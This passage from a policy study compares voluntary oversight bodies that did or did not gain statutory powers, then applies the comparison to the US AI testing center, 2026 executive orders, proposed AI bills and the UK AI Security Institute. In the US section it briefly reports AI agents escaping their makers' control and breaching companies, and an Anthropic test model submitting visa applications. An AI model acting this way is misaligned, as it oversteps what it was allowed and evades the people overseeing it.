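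In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the department itself, sending the Government Digital Service to DCMS, where the centre had begun, and moving AI strategy and the UK institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government). The closest equivalent to the old board is now the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, a pilot set up by the Government Digital Service that first met in March 2026. Its chair wrote in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that the panel is "not a governance body" and cannot confirm that public bodies are using AI responsibly.

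### What the centre lacked, and what its end cost

James had said in 2018 that the statute depended on parliamentary time, but Whittingdale did not give that reason when he dropped the plan. DCMS also introduced a long data protection bill in July 2022, which could have included a clause on the centre. Overlap with other bodies probably weakened the case for a statute, though ministers did not cite it either. The explanation that best fits the record is that ministers changed and interest faded. Each new minister inherited a predecessor's promise, and breaking it upset few people, because no company or public body needed the centre's approval for anything.

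The centre could have tried to change that early on. Under its terms of reference, it was to work out which powers it would need, and its strongest case was probably for a right to demand information about the algorithms that public bodies use. The best evidence for that right came too late, from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe such tools. Officials launched it in November 2021, two months after Whittingdale's statement, and a board member told The Record that central government departments made little use of it while it was voluntary.

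According to Tennison, government policy made the standard, one of the centre's main projects, compulsory for departments after the centre stopped being a separate body. This counts against the view that closing the centre ruined its work. No one has traced a particular unfair decision by a public body to the closure either. The centre never had the power to inspect an algorithm or stop its use, so closing it removed only a source of advice.

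Outside scrutiny weakened. The new panel first met two and a half years after the board ended, and Parliament lost the separate annual report that ministers had promised it. The unit's work has also become hard to trace. In October 2025 an MP asked how many staff were doing the unit's old job. The minister, Ian Murray, said on 20 October that its work on public-sector algorithms had joined the Government Digital Service (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The next day he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and the Government Digital Service's, and gave no current staff numbers for any part of the department (Parallel Parliament).

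## Which conditions decided the outcomes

Someone with official standing proposed a law for each of the nine bodies described so far, including the five that never became statutory regulators. Ministers promised legislation for the transplant authority and the data ethics centre. In the United States, a federal task force asked Congress to legislate on recombinant DNA, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Congress to create an independent forensic agency. Recommendations and promises are therefore poor guides to whether a voluntary body will become a statutory regulator. The cases differed more in who had to deal with the body, who defied it and what was happening when its status changed.

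| Body | Founder and year | Means of influence | Hold-outs | What changed its status | Outcome | Years to Act / to powers in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Safety of Drugs (UK) | Health ministers, 1963 | Trade associations' promise; doctors' prescribing | Five makers by 1965, which the minister put down to misunderstanding | A bill planned from the start | Conversion | 5 / 8 |
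| Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme (UK) | Agriculture ministry and manufacturers, 1957 | Association membership; later, refusal to supply | Importers of uncleared products | European objection to the boycott | Conversion | 28 / 29 |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (US) | NIH; first met 1975 | Grant conditions | Martin Cline; companies were outside the rules | No law; NIH replaced it in 2019 | Continuation without powers | None |
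| Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (UK) | Education ministers, 1976 | Researchers' agreement | None known | Regulations under a 1974 Act; then lower estimates of risk | Absorption, 1984 | Act already in force / under 2 |
| Voluntary Licensing Authority for IVF (UK) | Medical Research Council and a royal college, 1985 | Research funding; professional standing | Ian Craft | Attempts to ban embryo research | Conversion | 5 / 6 |
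| Forensic Science Regulator (England and Wales) | Home Office; first holder 2008 | Police purchasing; court rules | Police forces' own units | An MP's place in a ballot | Conversion | 13 / 15 |
| National Commission on Forensic Science (US) | Justice Department and NIST, 2013 | Advice to the Attorney General | State laboratories could ignore it | A new Attorney General let it expire | Closure, 2017 | None |
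| Xenotransplantation authority (UK) | Health secretary, 1997 | Guidance to NHS hospitals | None known | Too few applications | Closure, 2006 | None |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK) | Digital department, 2018 | Advice | Nobody needed its approval | Ministers dropped the planned statute | Absorption | None |

### How long the law took

Four of the nine bodies became statutory regulators, after anything from 5 to 28 years. Much of the difference came from how late anyone in authority asked for a law. The pesticides scheme had run for ten years when its advisory committee recommended compulsory licensing in 1967, and the Forensic Science Regulator had been at work for five when the Home Office consulted on legal powers in 2013. Legislation followed 18 years after the recommendation for pesticides, and between seven and eight years after the consultation for forensic science. For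 medicines and IVF, a committee had called for legislation before the voluntary body started work, and the wait from that call was about five and a half years for medicines and just over six for IVF. Pesticides took longest whether counted from the start of the scheme or from the recommendation, and it was the only case in which ministers shelved a finished bill.

A voluntary body has to survive until it gains legal backing, which can take many years. The American forensic commission had to be renewed every two years. Under the same rule, home secretaries would have had to renew the English Regulator six times between 2008 and 2021, and a single missed renewal would have closed the office. The American commission existed for four years, and among the bodies that gained legal backing, only the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group got it within that time.

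### Disasters and hold-outs

Only one of the four conversions, that of medicines, followed a nationally known disaster. Even then, thalidomide led first to a voluntary committee and only five years later to an Act. No one had died from embryo research or genetic engineering when Parliament and ministers regulated them. The Home Office first proposed powers for the Forensic Science Regulator four years before the Randox affair, and Parliament took nearly four years after it to grant them. In the United States, Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial did not lead Congress to give the recombinant DNA committee any powers, because the medicines regulator already had them.

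A disaster can produce a law quickly, but the law usually addresses the harm that has just happened. After the DNOC poisonings, the 1952 Act protected farm workers, but no law regulated the pesticides themselves for another three decades.

Hold-outs appeared in three of the four conversions, but only the pesticide importers clearly caused a change in the law, and they needed help from the European Commission. Ian Craft's defiance showed that the IVF authority was weak, but a dispute about embryo research forced ministers to act, even though the scientists in that field were complying. Police forces missed their deadlines for years, and no minister hurried a bill. The drug companies hardly defied the Committee on Safety of Drugs, so a scheme can become statutory without a notorious hold-out.

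The cases without hold-outs are more informative. No hospital defied the transplant authority because hardly any wanted to do the operation, and no company defied the data ethics centre because it never asked companies for anything they could refuse. All four bodies that became statutory regulators made regular demands on identifiable people, who had to submit a drug or a pesticide, apply for a licence, or meet an accreditation deadline. Such a body builds up files and trained staff and learns the limits of its influence, so a government that wants to legislate can turn an existing routine into law. The American recombinant DNA committee also worked this way but never got a statute, so a regular routine was not enough by itself.

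### What the regulated parties wanted

In several cases, the people being overseen wanted a law. Pesticide manufacturers wanted one that would bind their competitors, and embryo researchers wanted one that would protect their work from a ban. Their support did not guarantee a quick result, and the pesticide manufacturers, who first asked in the early 1960s, waited years. Most respondents to the government's consultation on data ethics also wanted the centre put on a statutory footing, but this never happened.

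Opposition had a more consistent effect. American biologists lobbied against the stricter recombinant DNA bills, and Congress passed none of them. American prosecutors complained about the forensic commission, and the Justice Department, which employs prosecutors, let it lapse. In the four conversions, the regulated parties argued over details, but no powerful group among them opposed statutory regulation itself. Small British pesticide firms feared that the 1985 Act would help importers, but the multinationals had more influence. The IVF case had fierce opponents, but they opposed the research and did not mind somebody licensing the clinics.

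### Legal flaws, existing regulators and parliamentary time

Of the nine schemes, only the pesticides scheme faced a legal objection to its own methods. The manufacturers lost their boycott in 1983 and ministers announced legislation in May 1984, after complaints about imports had achieved nothing lasting in more than twenty years. A legal flaw is therefore a strong cause where it exists, but it is rare. It is also hard to predict, because Britain's competition authority had accepted the boycott.

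Whether a regulator already existed affected the form of the outcome more than the likelihood of a law. Britain's health and safety authorities could give the rules on genetic engineering legal force in under two years, and they then absorbed the advisory group. The American medicines regulator took over decisions on gene therapy. In both cases oversight became legally binding, but the original expert body lost its separate role. No regulator was doing similar work when Parliament legislated on IVF, and a later plan to move IVF regulation into other regulators failed.

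Since the 1960s, ministers have used almost the same words to blame the absence of a law on a lack of parliamentary time. Kenneth Robinson did so for medicines in 1966, John Horam for transplants in 1997 and Margot James for data ethics in 2018. Only Robinson's government produced the bill. The excuse was weak in the other two cases, since later bills on human tissue and on data could each have included a clause giving the body its powers. A suitable bill explains when a body gets its powers, as the ballot for private members' bills does for the Forensic Science Regulator, but it does not explain why ministers use the chance for one body and not another.

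### Falling estimates of risk

When experts conclude that a danger is smaller than they feared, the effect on regulation depends on whether the law it needs already exists. Falling estimates of the risk from recombinant DNA helped defeat the bills in Congress but did not stop the British regulations, which were made under an existing Act. British ministers also shelved the pesticides bill in 1972, when farmers were using less of the persistent insecticides that had alarmed conservationists.

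Sustained concern does not produce a law either. The transplant authority grew more concerned about pig viruses over time, and data ethics became a larger public issue between 2018 and 2021. The number of applications affected the transplant authority's fate more than the size of the danger did.

### When the threat of a law works

A common explanation among scholars for why firms regulate themselves voluntarily is that they fear legislation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) gave an influential account of how a regulator should use this kind of fear. They recommended that it start with persuasion, move to harsher measures if a firm defies it, and relax again when the firm co-operates. They pictured these measures as an "enforcement pyramid", with the mildest and most frequent at the bottom. They argued that the tougher the sanction at the top, the less often the regulator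 will need it, because agencies can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks".

A voluntary body has only the lower levels of this pyramid. Its ultimate sanction is a new statute, which only ministers and Parliament can deliver. A statute is badly suited to punishing a single hold-out because it is slow and also falls on the firms that complied. Voluntary bodies managed best when they could rely on someone else to impose a faster sanction. NIH could restrict Martin Cline's grants, and doctors could decline to prescribe an uncleared drug, but the IVF authority could call on no one with a sanction that would hurt Craft.

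Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries. "Shadow of hierarchy" means the possibility that government will step in. They found that the threat of legislation prompted the industries to regulate themselves, but weakened once the industries' promises had averted the law. The industries then performed differently because they had different market incentives to keep their promises.

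The British cases fit both halves of this finding. The Medical Research Council and its partner college agreed on voluntary licensing for IVF within a fortnight of a hostile debate in the Lords. Ministers dropped the pesticides bill in 1972 because the scheme was working, and uncleared imports were a problem again within a few years. Most dealers then complied because of a market incentive, the fear that manufacturers would cut off their supplies.

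A credible threat of legislation can also fail. In a discussion paper for the London School of Economics, Niclas Meyer examined firms that move freight by a combination of transport methods. The European Commission threatened to legislate, the firms believed it, and public authorities had a good deal of control over the industry's negotiations. Meyer found that the threat was counterproductive, even though these conditions were supposed to be ideal for self-regulation.

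The threat of a law works only on people who would be worse off under one. It worked on drug companies that expected a statutory regulator to be slower and stricter than Dunlop's committee. It could not work on the pesticide manufacturers' association, which had asked for a statute, or on embryo researchers, who feared the lack of one. Those groups wanted something close to what Ayres and Braithwaite call "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state approves them and enforces them when private enforcement fails. The statutory code for forensic science is similar, as it keeps the model of the Regulator's old voluntary code but now needs Parliament's approval.

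This also helps explain why success sometimes removed the demand for a law. Critics of medicines and pesticides wanted safer products, and when the voluntary schemes seemed to supply them, ministers could put off a bill. American politicians likewise lost interest once NIH had a broader committee and the experiments had harmed nobody. IVF was different because only Parliament could settle whether embryo research was allowed, however well the clinics behaved, and five years without a scandal made MPs more willing to allow it. Voluntary success weakens the case for a law when people want a result that volunteers can deliver, but it can strengthen the case when they want permission or a binding guarantee.

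### A further case: healthcare safety investigators in England

This explanation was drawn from nine cases, so it is likely to fit them. The case of England's healthcare safety investigators was not used to form it and provides a modest check.

Ministers set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2017 inside an NHS body, the Trust Development Authority, and modelled it on transport accident investigators. It investigated harm to patients to learn from it, without blaming anyone. The Health and Care Act 2022 replaced it with a statutory body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which says it started work on 1 October 2023. The Act therefore came five years after the branch was set up and the statutory powers about six years after, much the same as for IVF.

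HSSIB can enter premises and demand documents, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), but it cannot punish anyone. The law forbids the unauthorised disclosure of what people tell HSSIB's investigators, an arrangement known as "safe space".

Most of the conditions were met. The investigators regularly worked with NHS staff and hospitals, and the clauses could be included in a large health bill. No powerful group objected. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), the Conservative health spokeswoman Caroline Johnson recalled that the doctors' regulator, the doctors' union and the association of NHS trusts had all supported the new body. Karin Smyth, now a health minister, had called it "a really important new body" in 2021.

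But the case also shows a gap in the list of conditions. The main argument for the statute was that doctors and nurses would speak frankly about mistakes only if they believed their words could not be used against them, which involved neither a disaster nor a hold-out. An office inside the NHS could promise this protection but could not make disclosure an offence. This resembles the embryo researchers' need for legal permission more than the pesticide makers' trouble with competition law, but in all three cases the voluntary body, or the people it oversaw, needed something that only a statute could supply. The Forensic Science Regulator has since found the same need on a small scale, when organisations asked for formal demands so that they could share case files safely.

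The statutory body was then nearly merged into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare providers and can prosecute them. Penny Dash, who had reviewed patient safety for the government, recommended the move in July 2025, and ministers included it in the Health Bill of May 2026. *What does the Health Bill do* (2026), from the health research charity Nuffield Trust, explains that the commission would have taken on nearly all the body's powers, with an "internal wall" to keep evidence confidential. Smyth argued that patients and staff had more than 70 channels for giving feedback and that HSSIB had been too isolated to have much effect. She promised not to start the transfer until the commission, which had well-known failings, had improved.

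The merger drew objections from almost every side. Johnson knew of no royal college or union that backed it. She said the body had issued only 56 recommendations, against 1,400 from 30 public inquiries, so abolishing it would do little to simplify the system. This addresses the complaint about clutter but not Dash's other point, that investigations rarely lead to real improvements. A stronger objection was that the investigators might need to criticise the commission. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs that this would be very difficult from inside it. In the debate published as Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* (2026), the MP Sir Bernard Jenkin said that Dash "fails to make the case for what it recommends". Even the commission, which was to take over the body, warned that it might end up arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC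 warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*.

In October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords, the government dropped the plan to transfer HSSIB's functions (Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026)). On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care revised its account of the bill to say that HSSIB would keep its current status in legislation. Days later, after protests from MPs of several parties, the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, also dropped plans to abolish Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients (Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026)).

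The retreat resembles the government's 2013 decision to keep the fertility regulator. In both cases ministers had to propose the change openly, and the people who dealt with the body had months to say why they needed it. The data ethics centre's board, which had no statute, closed without an announcement. But a statute does not guarantee survival, since the same Health Bill abolishes NHS England, which is also statutory and far larger. The investigators probably survived because the procedure was public and the professions involved were willing to use it.

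The episode also limits the claim about existing regulators. Although the Care Quality Commission existed throughout, Parliament created a separate body in 2022 and the government chose to keep it in 2026. An existing regulator can absorb new work more easily when that work is compatible with its current job. Safety inspectors could take on genetic engineering laboratories fairly easily, but an organisation that prosecutes hospitals has trouble promising hospital staff confidentiality.

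### What so few cases can show

Nine cases can disprove a general claim more easily than they can support one. Parliament regulated IVF without a disaster, so a disaster is not necessary. The recombinant DNA committee had regular work and a good record but did not get a statute, so those conditions do not guarantee one. But a condition present in all four conversions may have been there by coincidence, and with seven candidate conditions, anyone could find a combination that fits all nine outcomes.

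The cases are also not independent. All four conversions are British, as is HSSIB, while neither of the American bodies received a statute. British ministers usually control the parliamentary timetable and can expect to pass a bill they care about, whereas an American department must persuade a Congress it does not control. Two American failures are too few to show how much this difference matters, but it would be rash to apply the British intervals to an American body.

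The labels also depend on when the outcomes are judged, and neither the American commission nor the data ethics centre lasted as long as the slower conversions took. Some labels are also debatable. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group counts here as absorbed, but someone more interested in the legal duty on laboratories than in the group could call it a conversion.

With those reservations, three conditions look necessary for a voluntary body to become a statutory regulator. The body must make regular demands on identifiable people, no powerful group among those people can oppose having a law at all, and the body must last until a government is ready to legislate. All four bodies that became regulators met these conditions, and so did the healthcare investigators. The transplant authority and the data ethics centre did not make regular demands on identifiable people. Congress faced determined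 opposition to a law on recombinant DNA, and the American forensic commission had powerful critics and did not last long.

The other conditions matter less. A disaster or a defiant hold-out strengthens the case for a law, and a need that only a statute can meet gives people a reason to keep asking for one. A bill already before the legislature affects when the change happens. Lower estimates of risk can stop a law from passing, but they did not stop Britain from using one it already had. An existing regulator can provide legal force sooner, but the original body usually loses its independence.

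## The US government's AI testing center

The US government's AI testing center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, the standards agency that had co-founded the short-lived commission on forensic science. No act of Congress created the center, so the commerce secretary can reorganise or close it without asking Congress.

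President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. But its staff kept testing models and published an evaluation of one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

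The institute had signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and renegotiated the first two to fit the new administration's instructions. By then officials had grown more worried about what the models could do. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Axios reported that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps", much as British drug companies had preferred Dunlop's committee to a hurried law.

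Later in 2026 the department renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI. Because no statute fixes the center's name or duties, each administration can rewrite both. NIST now describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research, and lists these tasks:

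- make "voluntary agreements with private sector SI developers and evaluators"
- lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- compare American and rival countries' systems, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter
- write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards
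- coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies"

The center measures, advises and coordinates, but none of its listed tasks lets it give orders to companies. The last task also puts it on the companies' side in disputes with foreign regulators, which is awkward for an office that has to judge those companies' products.

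### What an agreement gives the center

The agreements let government testers evaluate a model before its public release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can also assess it again after release and do related research.

The center cannot require a developer that has no agreement with it to hand over a model. It also cannot demand internal documents, delay a release or require anyone to fix a weakness its testers find. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to the center. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, said, "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong."

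Outsiders have trouble finding out what the companies have promised. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI the same month it announced them, and gave no explanation.

The documents that developers publish about their own testing give some indication of the center's influence. In their documents for GPT-5.6 and for the Mythos and Fable models, OpenAI and Anthropic each credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the center with none. This evidence is imperfect because companies choose what to include, and the center may have reported problems that the companies kept private. But a developer has little reason to credit one government's testers and leave out another's, so the center probably found less or shared less.

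### Money, leadership and publication

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. The American center does have respected experts, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

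The center has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House had him removed four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The halt was partial. The center's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale AI, through a partnership with the center, published DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. Neither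 publication shows the public how safe a new American model is.

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared political staff would alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

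The critics' fear is reasonable, but the center's formal position had already given it little protection. Months before the new arrangement became known, the White House had forced out Burns and the administration had stopped the reports. The loss of the published reports may matter more than who the center answers to, because without them nobody outside government can tell whether officials have softened a finding.

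### Pressure from the rest of the government

The federal government put heavy pressure on AI companies in 2026, but the center played only a small part in it. The strongest measure was export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Transformer reported that the administration had used them to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and had separately delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

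The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. But according to Transformer, which relies partly on anonymous sources and other outlets, the decision came out of a contest among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser; Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their results had little effect. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. If this account is right, the government stopped a model with a law written for another purpose and barely consulted its own specialists.

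In June Trump also signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers who joined would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Agencies would examine each model before other trusted partners received it, and would help choose those partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Even this voluntary scheme had opponents, and for several days commentators thought Sacks and Musk had persuaded Trump to drop it.

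On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final but did not release the document, the measures that testers would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework deals with models' ability to hack computer systems and came weeks after AI agents had escaped their makers' control and breached companies. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

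Officials have a good reason to keep some hacking tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. That reason does not apply to the rules on who submits a model, when, and what happens after a bad result. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is complying with the scheme. The British pesticides scheme lost public credibility through similar secrecy, even though most firms complied with it.

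At the end of September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

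Days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). One of its jobs was to reconcile factions in the Cabinet, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

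That week the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, would build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). No new law backed the demand, and according to a White House account the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Companies may still take it seriously, because the same administration had already blocked one developer's models.

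A reporting system must also define what to report, which can be hard. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, cited a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure as an example. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had not settled which incidents it covered.

In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines for the promises in the accord. By 31 December each was to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of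 the five commitments involves testing by the center. The administration has therefore given the job of checking the companies to auditors they hire, although it already has an office that tests their models.

### Proposed laws

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The proposals that matter most to the center fall into two groups. In June U.S. House members produced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would write the existing center into law, and a much larger draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. By December three stronger proposals, called FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, were under discussion, and Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares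 the three stronger proposals.

| Proposal | Government's testing body | Developers' duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Center gets a statutory place in NIST for five years and $20 million a year | None; agreements stay voluntary | Approved by a House committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | Center gets a statutory basis for three years, $100 million a year and fees, and licenses private auditors | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, have a licensed auditor | Discussion draft |
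| FRONTIER Act, revised version | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standards | No Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate by a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; center could limit the growth of capabilities | Meet government safety standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
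| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no licence | Obey a court order blocking a model | Leaked in October; company promised changes |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has the widest support. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in late June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported. It would protect the center's existence but not change its relationship with developers. One clause denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Another prevents the center from publishing information a company supplies unless the company consents, and bars any level of government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities.

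That second clause resembles the "safe space" that Parliament gave England's healthcare safety investigators, and it might make companies more open. It could also prevent regulators from acting on information about a serious danger that testers found in a company's own files. Developers would then have a reason to share information with the center and withhold it from regulators.

Some parts of the bill address the center's recent troubles. The director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy, could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, and could decide whether to publish evaluations. But the bill does not protect the director from dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns. It would also expire five years after enactment, so the center would again depend on renewal, as the forensic commission did.

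The center's funding is probably too small for its work. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the center needed. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

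The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Trahan, would turn the center into a regulator of auditors. It would work in this way:

1. The center would license private firms, called independent verification organizations, and set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest.
2. A licensed firm would audit a developer's compliance with the law and judge whether its precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.
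3. The center would review the results and could refer a case to the Attorney General.
4. For breaches of the rules on transparency and incident reporting, the Attorney General could seek a court order and penalties of up to $1 million, with each day of a continuing breach counting separately.

Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. If lives were at immediate risk, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that found a more efficient method could build a dangerous model that the rules didn't cover.

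The licensed auditors would have limited influence too. According to Transformer, a developer would be required to have an auditor but not to follow its recommendations. The draft's worst political problem was a clause overriding state laws on AI development. Most Democrats thought the clause too broad, and it left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass parts of the plan separately. In July they joined the Republican Scott Franklin in proposing the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers and set uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, which removed the Democrats' main objection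 to the June draft. The change also left the bill without its leading Republican for now. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

All three of the December proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because government staff would test models inside the companies, even before a company used a model internally. The other two would leave testing to independent organisations. The center now needs a company's permission to see a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, it could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

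Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues argue that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and the delay and later approval of GPT-5.6 support this argument. A statute would still make a significant difference, because developers would know in advance who decides and by what standard.

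Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. Unlike a licensing law, the draft would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The Next Web described the response in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

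None of these proposals had become law by early December. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had not scheduled votes on a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", a proposed ban on superintelligence or a safety bill from the Republican Josh Hawley (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

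Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, which improves the prospects of the stronger bills, but Trump could veto any of them. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment, which would be July 2028 if Trump signed it in January 2027.

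## The UK AI Security Institute, and AI bodies that already have legal powers

Like the American center, the UK institute is part of the government and has no statutory basis. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the AI safety summit he held at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and said it would not deal with bias or free speech.

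The institute had about £66 million a year in funding in 2025, several times as much as the American center. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defence, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That money must also help protect schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will get only part of it.

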